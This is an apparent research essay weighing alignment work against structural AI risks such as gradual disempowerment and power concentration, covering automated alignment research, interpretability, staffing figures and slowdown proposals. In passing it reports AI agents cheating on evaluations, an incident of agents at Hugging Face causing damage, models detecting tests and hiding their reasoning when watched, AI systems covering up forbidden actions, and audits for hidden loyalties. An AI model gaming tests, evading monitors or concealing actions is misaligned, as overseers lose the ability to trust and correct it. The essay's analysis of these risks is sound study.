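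People who blame competitive haste for the attack see it as evidence that a company under pressure will run powerful agents before it can contain them. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused it and OpenAI of irresponsible behaviour and said that the industry was "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Months before the attack, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation.

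Both explanations can be true, since one concerns why the agents tried to cheat and the other why they were able to do so much damage. A statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lends support to both. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Comparing developers under different amounts of commercial pressure could help separate the causes. If a developer in no hurry used similar training and saw just as much cheating, haste would explain little about why the agents tried to cheat, though it could still explain the poor containment.

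Under either explanation, people who raised their overall P(doom) after July had good reason to raise the part that concerns takeover. They had much less reason to change the part that concerns gradual disempowerment by obedient AI, because the agents at Hugging Face were not obedient.

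## How tractable and how neglected each kind of work is

Even with reliable probability estimates, a researcher choosing what to work on would need to know how tractable and how neglected each problem is. The common view that alignment is more tractable and structural risk more neglected is roughly right, but tractability and neglectedness vary about as much within each field as between the two.

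### Alignment research with a scoreboard

Some of the best recent evidence that alignment is tractable comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as deceiving users or flattering them. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received scores on public tests. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

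The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that their best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's first score and a perfect one. The methods also improved scores on a test the agents had not seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. Sonnet's best method closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, while Anthropic's full process for the commercial version closed 72 percent.

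Few people studying institutions can test an idea in half an hour. Alignment research also has obvious users, since a company can adopt a better training method in its next model. Companies can reassign staff quickly too. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it would delay training its next model from November to January and move more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

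This progress counts only if the tests measure what matters. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the company's summary of the experiment, calls it "enormously challenging" to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. The benchmarks measure known failures. A model with a perfect score on a deception test might still deceive people in a situation the test's designers didn't anticipate, or once it is capable enough to get away with it.

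Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because they are easy to measure. They contrast these failures with harder tasks, such as supervising AI on work that people cannot check or getting a model to reveal everything it knows, where an automated researcher could make mistakes that human judges would miss. Even with objective tests, a later check found what the human researchers considered cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4 percent. For example, some agents repeated the same method until random variation gave it a better score.

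The experiment also suggests that one more person may add least to the part of alignment with the fastest feedback. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try many ideas while the humans could not revise an idea after submitting it. But the agents did no better when they started from the humans' ideas.

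Supporters of deferral usually want to leave structural problems to future AI, but current AI already seems able to work on measurable alignment failures. Human alignment researchers are therefore likely to be most useful on tasks that nobody knows how to score, where alignment is much closer to structural work in tractability.

### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, has had talented people, real systems to study and plenty of money. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* tells its history. Researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would represent one concept, such as cats, but soon gave up on that. In 2023 they found that particular combinations of neurons seemed to represent concepts, and the field received tens of millions of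 dollars. By 2024 and 2025 the methods that had worked on simplified models were failing on real ones. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. For practical purposes such as lie detection, simpler methods generally worked as well as the maps.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. By then the field had grown in five years from a handful of researchers to hundreds. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from reverse-engineering whole models to working on problems where it could measure its progress.

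Anthropic's interpretability team has now done something similar. It long aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more. Another is the need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

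The change is partly a success story. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic's researchers use to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of a model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two together and give higher rewards to descriptions that preserve more information. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool turned up cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

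Lindsey reports that tools like this now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The team found a tractable problem by setting aside the harder one of reaching a complete understanding. This counts as progress on alignment only if the harder problem doesn't need solving. Imperfect monitors may be enough if people can keep correcting AI as it improves, but if capability jumps suddenly, as Soares expects, a complete understanding might be the only thing that still works afterwards.

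It may also be too early to give up on completely understanding AI models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. In a preliminary audit of one mid-sized model, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of what he calls neuron poles had one main function. Some people at OpenAI called the work a historic breakthrough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, judged it important but overhyped, and saw no sign that alignment would soon be solved. After years of well-funded work, specialists still disagree about how tractable the central problem of interpretability is. There is even less reason to expect a confident answer about gradual disempowerment, a problem named only in 2025.

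### The complaint that structural work is not ready

The organisation 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, takes structural risks seriously but is cautious about sending people to work on them. It labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory", a term it uses for less thorough reviews. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, finds it unclear which interventions would be best, and guesses that more research would be most useful. It still thinks some people should probably be working on the problem.

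The profile lists remedies that Kulveit and colleagues have suggested, including ways to measure human and AI influence, higher taxes on AI revenue, stronger democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people while staying competitive. Some of these are closer to goals than to projects. A new researcher who wants to strengthen democratic processes, for example, still has to work out a specific project.

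80,000 Hours is more confident about the problem of power concentration, which it ranks among the most pressing in the world, and it thinks some useful work is already possible. But it still advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because the field is so young and badly executed plans could backfire. For people who are well placed to help, it says working on the problem is probably their best option.

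That advice is consistent, because a field of a few dozen people can't train hundreds of newcomers at once, and a clumsy campaign against a president's use of AI could turn a shared concern into a partisan one. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile, called it an interim overview in the forum post *New 80k problem profile*. Some of the people she describes worry mostly about the head of an AI company taking over, others about a head of state. She also wished researchers understood better how much of the danger comes from deliberate power grabs and how much from people losing their economic importance. The answer matters in practice, because a rule that stops a general from staging a coup does little for citizens who have slowly lost their economic importance.

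Michael Dickens is more pessimistic. He spent three months surveying AI safety work to find neglected projects, on commission from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. He called several problems extremely important and more neglected than misalignment, including gradual disempowerment, the welfare of digital minds and the risk of acting on a false moral theory. He did not prioritise any of them because he saw "no visible path" to solving them before AI transforms society.

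He reasoned that either the deferral argument was right and these problems could wait for transformative AI, or early choices would become permanent and there was too little time to solve them anyway. He recognized that there might instead be enough time to make progress but not enough to postpone starting. He thought this unlikely because it requires such specific timing, but admitted that he had not given it much thought. He also said he was quite uncertain about leaving these problems out.

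The dilemma also overlooks that most useful work makes a bad outcome somewhat less likely without fully solving the problem. For example, a rule against hidden loyalties in military AI could prevent one kind of coup, even though it would not solve power concentration. Researchers could write that rule without knowing how society should look in a hundred years.

Dickens himself made an exception for animals, the subject of two of his four main recommendations. He feared that AI aligned with humans might still be bad for animals. Like a coup, this would not be a failure of intent alignment, and the same dilemma would seem to rule out working on it. But he had a specific project in mind, which was to persuade AI companies to train their models to consider animal welfare, and one leading company already used a test for this. His dilemma therefore seems to matter only until somebody proposes a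 good project.

Dickens's other two recommendations were to talk to policymakers about extinction risk and to draft legislation. He also passed over alignment research, partly because other people were already funding it and partly because he thinks nobody is close to a solution. He was more hopeful about politics, noting that a California AI safety bill had passed the legislature and failed only because of a veto. One near miss is weak evidence, though California later adopted a different law. A funder who followed Dickens would not assign the next researcher to either technical alignment or structural risk.

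### Four projects that someone could start

The easiest way to judge whether structural work is ready is to look at actual proposals, and two lists are useful for this. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, published a list of research questions in 2025, a few months after the paper. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from 2026, is more about organisations that people could found.

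**Testing the character of AI models.** Forethought proposes an independent organisation that would compare the rules AI companies publish for their models with how the models behave under realistic pressure, such as in long conversations or group work. It would also consider when a model should refuse to help with an apparent power grab that breaks no obvious law. It would need machine learning engineers and people who know constitutional law. They might write a few hundred cases in which an official asks for help postponing an election or sidelining a court, run every major model through them and publish the results. The project would be working if companies rewrote unclear rules and their next models followed the rules more often. It could fail unnoticed if models detect the tests and behave well only during them, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests they might. Forethought is already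 working on this project.

A second organisation would audit models for sabotage and secret allegiances. To test its skill, one team could train a hidden loyalty into some models and another could try to identify them, aiming to find most of them while wrongly flagging few clean models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the text-translation tool did better than those without it. Forethought also wants to know whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage the audit itself, which matters because developers increasingly use models to check models. It would like to involve people with experience in American national security, since governments are more likely to listen to them about foreign sabotage. The main weakness of such tests is that real attackers may hide a loyalty in ways the test team never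 tried.

**A pledge among AI researchers.** Engineers at AI companies have leverage because they are hard to replace, but they will lose much of it once AI automates their work. Forethought suggests an informal union whose members promise to act together if a company crosses agreed lines. They might refuse to join a government AI project unless its models are required to refuse to assist blatant power grabs and outsiders can verify this. A former machine learning researcher and an experienced campaigner could run the union. A company accepting a condition it had previously refused would be much better evidence of success than the number of signatures, because signing is easy. This is more organising than research, though somebody has to draft the conditions and study how earlier groups of technology workers fared. Forethought warns that the union could backfire.

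**Measuring whether people still decide.** Douglas said the search for indicators of disempowerment was the project he most wished he could do himself, though he was making no effort to do it. A social scientist with access to a welfare office could record how often staff overrule an AI system's recommendations. A falling rate might mean that the system had improved or that staff had stopped checking. To find out which, the researcher could insert some wrong recommendations with the office's consent, count how many the staff catch, and correct the rest before they affect anyone. The indicator would be validated if offices with low scores later struggled to work during a computer failure or to carry out a policy change.

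These projects are about as well defined as much alignment research. The first two also share its advantages, because they use real models, give results within weeks or months, and have companies as customers. The pledge and the indicators depend much more on persuading people to cooperate, and people may not act on a measurement even if it is sound.

Douglas expected that a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his questions in 10 to 20 hours. He offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and a later note on the list records seven. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people were able to start and that not many did.

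Other items on his list are much less ready. Douglas wants a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's values, something like game theory for agents made of other agents. He expects this to be extremely hard, and his best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned AI to work it out, though he would still try in advance. His guess matches the argument for deferral, even though he co-wrote the paper that supporters of deferral most often have to answer.

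It can also be hard to tell whether a structural project would help. Douglas proposed building AI that complements people instead of replacing them. A critic replied that more useful AI of any kind attracts more investment in AI, that its abilities would transfer to autonomous systems, and that full automation would follow soon anyway. Douglas answered that the period in which a person with AI outperforms AI alone is especially valuable and so worth lengthening, but they did not settle the disagreement.

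### How many people work on each side

Counts of the people in these fields are rough, and different authors count different things.

| Kind of work | Estimate | Date | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | About 600, up from 300 in 2022 | 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
| Non-technical AI safety | About 500, up from 100 in 2022 | 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
| Alignment and control | About 1,000 | Not given | People |
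| AI-enabled power concentration | A few dozen, fewer of them full-time | Not given | People |
| Reverse-engineering of models | 100–200 | 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
| Interpretability for immediate safety problems | 30–60 | 2025 | Full-time equivalents |

The first two rows come from a single 2025 estimate of the whole field's growth. The 1,000 figure is from 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, which adds that for many other risks the number is in the tens. The last two rows are from Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025). At the midpoints of those ranges, about three times as many people in 2025 worked on the kind of interpretability that the Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams have moved away from as on the kind they have moved towards.

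Non-technical work as a whole no longer looks especially neglected. In 2022 it had one full-time worker for every three in technical work, and by 2025 the two had almost equal numbers. At those growth rates, non-technical work would have overtaken technical work during 2026. But much of it uses safety laws, international agreements and public campaigns to try to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. The neglected part of structural work concerns what happens when AI does what it is told. Anthropic's latest transfer of more than 100 employees probably involved more people than were working on AI-enabled power concentration worldwide, at least by the count in the table.

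Funding figures are less reliable. Dickens believes that technical safety research gets much more money than policy work, from both philanthropists and companies, but he says he did not seriously try to measure the difference. His rough estimate is that putting safety ideas into practice, by drafting laws and persuading officials, gets less than a tenth as much money as all the research. He also cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three AI governance researchers for every advocate. If that is right, advocacy is more neglected than research within AI governance.

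Staffing can also change quickly. Anthropic moved its employees within weeks. Outside the companies, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197*, in early December 2026, that people had recently been talking a lot about what they would do with an aligned superintelligence, a question most had long avoided. More talk doesn't necessarily mean more staff, but anyone who enters structural research because few people work on it will probably find others joining them.

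### Does neglect mean opportunity or difficulty?

A field with few people is attractive because the first to join can take the best projects. Dickens tentatively assumes that the value of extra effort is inversely proportional to the effort already there. If so, an additional person in a field of 30 would achieve about 33 times as much as one in a field of 1,000, other things being equal.

A neglected field is rarely like a crowded one in every other respect. It may have few researchers because capable people looked at it, found no way to make progress and left. Its first researchers may also achieve less than later ones because they have no data, mentors or shared methods. In 2026, for example, someone with a theory of disempowerment would have few colleagues who could tell them if it was wrong.

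One way to tell an overlooked field from a hopeless one is to look for failed attempts. Interpretability has many, as hundreds of people spent years on the ambitious version and two leading teams have moved on. That is evidence of difficulty, even if Cammarata turns out to be right. So few people have tried to prevent power concentration by AI that nobody can yet say how tractable the problem is. There is at least one reason for hope, since most powerful people would lose if a rival took everything. Dickens's failure to find a path is weak evidence of difficulty because he considered these problems only briefly.

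When a kind of work has no track record, it makes sense to try a few projects to find out how tractable it is. Even if these projects failed, they would be valuable because they would show whether more people should follow. Moving half the field at once, before those results are in, would be a mistake.

Structural work faces organised opposition. Alignment work mostly doesn't, since few companies lobby against teaching models to be honest. Dickens considers AI companies' policy spending mostly counterproductive because they use most of it to argue against safety regulation. A small group of researchers may do good work and still lose to well-funded opponents, but a little effort can go further where the opposition has less money. Forethought makes this second point about space policy, where it estimates total lobbying at tens of millions of dollars a year.

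### Structural work under other names

A sceptic could reply that structural risk isn't neglected. Political scientists study coups, labour economists study automation, and competition authorities try to restrain powerful companies. Thousands of people do this work for a living, and many are better trained for it than anyone who came to the subject through AI safety.

Much of what political scientists and economists already know is useful. Researchers who want to prevent an AI-enabled coup should begin with why past coups failed, and AI safety researchers can draw on existing work about how oil wealth affects democracy. But most of this expertise comes from a world in which institutions need people. Douglas complained that many existing models of a post-AI economy take property rights as given, when the question is whether they would survive. Similarly, a competition authority that asks mainly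 whether a merger will raise prices could miss the problem in Critch's story of automated companies, where prices fall.

A fair test of existing research's relevance to structural AI risk is whether it would still apply if human labour lost its value. A study of how unemployment benefits affect job searches mostly fails this test. A study of why soldiers refuse orders passes, even if its author has never thought about AI. By this standard, existing social science offers much that researchers can use but few complete answers.

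A comparison that counts labour economists as working on structural risk should also count people outside the dedicated safety field who work on alignment. One tracker, which uses a language model to sort papers by title and abstract, counted 954 AI safety papers for 2026. Only 150 of them had a known safety organisation or funder behind them, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated field, whom a count of its staff may miss.

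Regulators can demand documents, block mergers and fine companies, which no research institute can do. A researcher who persuaded a large competition authority to examine who controls automated companies could achieve more than another decade of papers from outside would. People who can work inside such bodies are therefore especially valuable, which may be part of what "well placed" means in the advice on power concentration.

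### Acting before the problem is visible

A more general objection is that early work on structural problems is pointless. If a society would not act against gradual disempowerment when people could see it happening, it is very unlikely to act now, when they can't. If it would act later, early work is unnecessary.

The objection is right that people respond better to visible problems, but by then they may no longer have the power to act. Suppose advocates have a 10 percent chance of getting a safeguard adopted before the problem is obvious and a 30 percent chance afterwards. If an early safeguard works 80 percent of the time, and a late one only 20 percent because automated police are already in place, the early attempt succeeds 8 percent of the time and the late one 6 percent. These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would favour waiting, but they illustrate how a late attempt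 can be less likely to succeed even when people are more willing to act.

Acting early can also require far fewer people. Once millions have lost their jobs and their influence, restoring that influence would take a mass movement or a new constitution. Today a handful of AI companies could adopt a rule against hidden loyalties, and a few hundred engineers could make it awkward for them to refuse, even if most voters had never heard of the problem.

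Research can also make a problem visible sooner. If the welfare office in the earlier example finds that its staff now catch only one planted error in ten, a newspaper can report the loss of human control and a minister has to explain it. Without the measurement, people might notice the loss only when they tried to change a policy and couldn't.

The objection does hold against measures that demand a large sacrifice from nearly everyone in advance. A tax heavy enough to stop companies from automating would raise prices and put a country at a disadvantage to prevent a harm that most of its voters had never seen. Douglas thinks regulatory barriers of this kind are basically doomed in the long run but pretty crucial in the short run, and that somebody has to work out which ones would be both useful and feasible.

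## How work on one problem helps or harms the other

Alignment research and structural research affect each other. An agreement that slows the race between companies gives alignment researchers more time, and a better way of training AI can lead companies to deploy it before governments are ready. Comparing the two fields by tractability and neglect leaves out these side effects, which can be as large as the result the researcher was aiming for.

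### Racing leaves less time for safety

A company that holds back a model for more safety tests loses customers, investors and staff to rivals that don't. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that OpenAI wrote into its rules in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. More alignment research would not remove this competitive pressure, because a company may know how to make its model safer and still not take the time to do it.

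In July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies gave the same explanation in an open letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

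Christiano went further in the third of his November lectures. He thinks developers probably need to slow down now and use the time to build reliable ways of slowing down again, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He meant that they should stop training bigger, smarter models, not abandon AI. He fears the United States will conclude that further development is unsafe only after an adversary has obtained the key technology. American leaders would then have to choose between continuing work they consider dangerous and stopping while the adversary carries on.

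In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published a few days later, Christiano blamed part of this problem on weak security at AI companies. If a company built a very powerful system and delayed deploying it, a foreign government might steal the system or the methods behind it. The company would then have a close rival and would be under strong pressure to deploy. Whether alignment researchers get any extra time can therefore depend on better security.

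Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. Mowshowitz reports that Boaz Barak's plan to keep humans in control through AI monitoring also needs a cap on the rate of AI progress. Barak does not know a good way to set that cap, so his largely technical plan depends on an institution that nobody has designed.

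A short delay might not achieve much, though. Wei Dai has suggested that each extra month could be more valuable than the one before, because many separate things can go wrong. Suppose a good outcome requires solving five independent problems. If extra time raises the chance of solving each one from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of solving all five rises only from 3 to 8 percent. A later increase from 80 to 90 percent on each problem raises the chance of solving all five from 33 to 59 percent. This is a reason to prefer lasting agreements to brief voluntary pauses.

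A slowdown could also make the race worse. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) warns that if a ban stopped companies from training new models but let them keep selling old ones, they might fight even harder for customers before it ended. Countries might race to do research as close as possible to a treaty's limit. Inspectors would struggle to tell alignment research from research that makes AI more capable, and developers might disguise training as ordinary use. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks people worry far too much that rivals would catch up if the leading American companies paused, although he agrees that theft could be a serious problem.

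Most of these objections concern how to design a slowdown, and researchers can work on that before alignment is solved. Verification looks especially useful, since without it each side has to trust its rival's word.

### How weak institutions could help a takeover

In the discussion of the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, one co-author wrote that a decent part of their interest in the subject came from its effect on takeover risk. They thought gradual disempowerment raises that risk much as racing does, but more generally, and admitted that the paper does not cover the connection much.

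A misaligned AI system trying to control a bank, a ministry and an army would normally have to break into all three. If people had already handed the daily running of each to AI because it was cheaper, the system might start with much of the access it needed.

In an earlier lecture, Christiano said that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut the system down, people on the street might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. This tactic should work less well in a country where citizens have good reason to trust official information. Institutions could still matter while a misaligned superintelligence is trying to take over, contrary to the takeover premise that they become irrelevant once it exists.

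A critic of the 2025 paper preferred to protect three specific conditions: developers can prevent serious lying by their AI, AI systems do not get strong property rights before people are confident they are aligned, and states do not end up in a war that makes them willing to gamble everything. The critic thought losing any of these would be catastrophic in many scenarios besides gradual disempowerment, so working on them directly might be better than attempting something more "systemic". That is good advice for choosing projects, but only the first condition is mainly technical, while the other two depend on law and diplomacy.

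The author expected the condition on AI rights to fail first, in practice if not in law, because competition would push people to give AI systems more power to make decisions. The author also wondered about a proposal to pay AI systems for revealing that they are misaligned. The proposal makes sense for a single developer, since a system that gains by confessing has less reason to hide its misalignment. But if many developers made such payments for years, AI systems might end up with wealth and a recognised claim to it.

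### Wei Dai on problems that leaders can see

In November 2025 Wei Dai argued that a good deal of alignment research may have little value, or even do harm, because it brings deployment forward. The argument has four steps.

1. Company leaders and policymakers can recognise some safety problems, which Dai calls legible, and are unlikely to allow deployment while these appear unsolved.
2. Other problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may deploy AI while these remain open.
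3. Solving a legible problem therefore removes a reason to wait, and deployment comes sooner.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concluded that making illegible problems legible is more important than attacking either kind directly, and almost as good as solving them.

Some illegible problems are structural. Dai's list includes the possibility that AI systems' skill at coordinating will concentrate resources and power, and the effect of enormous power on the people who hold it. One reader added gradual disempowerment. If Dai is right, success in alignment could remove a delay that also protected people from structural harm.

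Whether the argument works depends on how company leaders decide when to deploy. Suppose a visible problem needs four more years of research and a hidden one needs five. The table compares two companies, one that waits until it has solved every problem its leaders can see and one that deploys in year three regardless.

| What extra researchers do | Company that waits | Company that does not wait |
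|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deploys in year 4 with the hidden problem open | Deploys with both problems open |
| Solve the visible problem a year sooner | Deploys in year 3 with the hidden problem open | Deploys with only the hidden problem open |
| Make the hidden problem visible | Deploys in year 5 with neither problem open | Deploys with both problems open |

Faster work on the visible problem does harm when the company is patient, because the company then deploys two years before the hidden problem is solved, rather than one year before. When the company is impatient, the same work removes one of two dangers, and drawing attention to the hidden problem achieves nothing.

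Several readers thought real companies were closer to the impatient one. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fits neither type exactly. As Rodriguez recounts, the company discovered that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. The testers found that Astra could identify a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when it recognised that someone was reading. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

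*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model until January also suggests that visible problems can hold companies back. So far, though, such problems have delayed companies for weeks or months, not until someone found a solution. If a visible problem causes only a short delay, solving it early can remove only that short delay, and Dai's argument is much weaker.

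Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai acknowledged. Leaders may understand a problem but underestimate it, or take it seriously only after an accident. Most alignment work therefore probably has a small effect on the date of deployment, and people have to weigh that effect against the harm the work prevents. A method that greatly reduced deception in powerful models would be worth having even if companies deployed the models a month sooner as a result.

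Another reply Dai anticipated is that researchers may need experience with visible problems in current models before they can solve less visible ones in future models. This reply is based on Christiano's defence of training AI with human feedback. Dai would ask whether there are still less visible problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. One reader thought the real trouble with human feedback was that progress on visible problems can make hidden ones worse. A model that learns to please its graders may become better at hiding its faults from them.

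Another critic distrusted arguments that a good thing becomes bad because of how other people react to it. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could use the same defense, since their work would do no harm if everyone else handled it carefully. That seems right, so alignment researchers have to consider how companies will use their results.

Dai's argument favours only work that shows decision-makers a structural problem they had missed, or convinces them that such problems probably exist even when they cannot see any. It does not favour designing a tax plan for an automated economy, for example, because the plan would not delay deployment.

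### Casper's case against aligning superintelligence with its makers

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, objects to alignment research for a different reason. He thinks the basic danger is that superintelligence will give people raw power and easier access to dangerous technologies. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that much alignment work, though well-meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

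Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, told Shapira in 2026 that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He puts his P(doom) at between 5 and 10 percent and worries less about rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI and leaving the public enfeebled. If he is right about that danger, research that makes such AI obey its creators would make it more useful to those companies.

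Casper argued in 2022 that technical alignment was only one of several requirements for getting through the most dangerous period. Whoever controlled transformative AI would also have to be benevolent, stable, and able to keep others from building a rival system. Alignment research does nothing to make the people in control benevolent.

He doesn't reject all technical safety work. He spends about half his time on governance and much of the rest on safeguards that still work after someone tampers with a freely available model. These safeguards limit what anyone can do with a model, including people with no connection to its creator. He said that if the field made them about ten times as robust in the next few years, he might move entirely into governance.

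Casper also supports a pause in AI development, and his position depends on one. Nobody has to align superintelligence if it is never built, but if companies keep building it and only the alignment research stops, they may end up with a system that no one controls. An alignment researcher who resigns does not bring a pause closer unless the resignation changes minds, as Jacob Coxon's may have done in September. Shapira made the more practical complaint that he already has to persuade people that AI is dangerous and that alignment teams are doing too little, and he did not want to have to persuade them that those teams are harmful too.

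Stopping alignment research because of the structural harm it does would make sense only if that harm outweighed the reduction in takeover risk. Suppose the research cuts the chance of takeover from 10 to 5 percent, and lasting rule by a few companies would be half as bad as takeover. The research then does more harm than good only if it raises the chance of such rule by more than 10 percentage points. That could happen if the only thing keeping those companies from power were the lack of a reliably obedient superintelligence. It seems much less likely for research on detecting deception, which regulators and independent auditors can use as well as companies can.

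### One central project or many competitors

Remedies for different structural problems can also conflict. If a government merged its leading AI companies into one project, the project could stop to fix a safety problem without losing customers to a domestic rival. But the merger would also put the most powerful AI under a single chain of command, which would make an AI-enabled coup easier. Keeping several competitors would make a coup harder, but a company that stopped to fix a safety problem could lose customers to the others.

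The Windows on Theory essay presents this conflict as a choice between control and distribution. It is particularly concerned about concentrated power, and calls for governments to restrict access to AI only narrowly, in response to specific, measurable risks. Milder measures raise the same conflict. A pause could protect the leading companies from competitors who would otherwise catch up, much as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty protected the states that had already tested weapons. Very intrusive inspections could also give great power to whoever ran them.

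The conflict came up in September 2026, when Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law so that regulators would not treat a joint slowdown as collusion. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, saw such requests as leading firms seeking protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, the founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, asked why a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should set the rules for everyone.

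Amodei also proposed common safety standards through a new organisation. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* objects that companies that profit from AI should not decide alone how much risk society accepts. The critics may be right even if the companies are sincere. An agreement that lets firms stop racing also gives them practice in acting together against customers and new competitors. A public authority that could end the exemption would reduce this danger, though it would need enough technical knowledge to tell a safety measure from a commercial one.

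Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A tries to slow AI down without creating a single centre of power. As 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, the United States and China would make a verified deal to prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 instead of within a few years. The plan would let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, each side could use kill switches to destroy the computing power the other had added under its terms.

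Plan A shows that, at least on paper, racing can be reduced without reducing the number of developers, though inspectors would then have more developers to watch. Plan A would also make companies publish how they train frontier models, while Christiano wants them to secure their research secrets. The two demands are compatible if companies keep their methods secret until a deal is in force and publish them afterward. Publishing before a deal would help less careful competitors catch up, but publishing under one would make cheating easier to detect and let safety researchers learn from each other.

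### Work that serves both aims

Some projects address both kinds of danger. One, described earlier, is deciding when a model should refuse to help with a power grab and testing whether it refuses.

The Windows on Theory essay argues that AI systems should have good character but predicts that relying on it to prevent power grabs will fail. A model in a classified setting cannot go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it may not know that its task is part of a power grab. Military users will want systems that follow clear and predictable rules, and will press developers for models that refuse less. The essay also argues against an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on its own judgement.

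The objection to leaking is convincing, but refusing an order takes less independence than leaking does. The lack of context is a bigger problem, because it could lead a model to refuse legitimate orders or help with illegitimate ones. Rules could prevent some of these mistakes by covering acts that are suspicious in almost any context, such as deleting the records of an inquiry or hiding a system's loyalty from the people responsible for it.

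But a company's rule may not survive pressure from a powerful customer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described one such conflict to Mounk in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In June 2024 Anthropic agreed to supply its Claude models for classified work, with restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late 2025 a senior Pentagon official found the restrictions too onerous and tried to renegotiate them. When Anthropic refused to give up either, the Pentagon ended the contract and declared Claude a supply chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for companies such as Huawei. The dispute was about who may decide what a model refuses to do, so better training could not have settled it.

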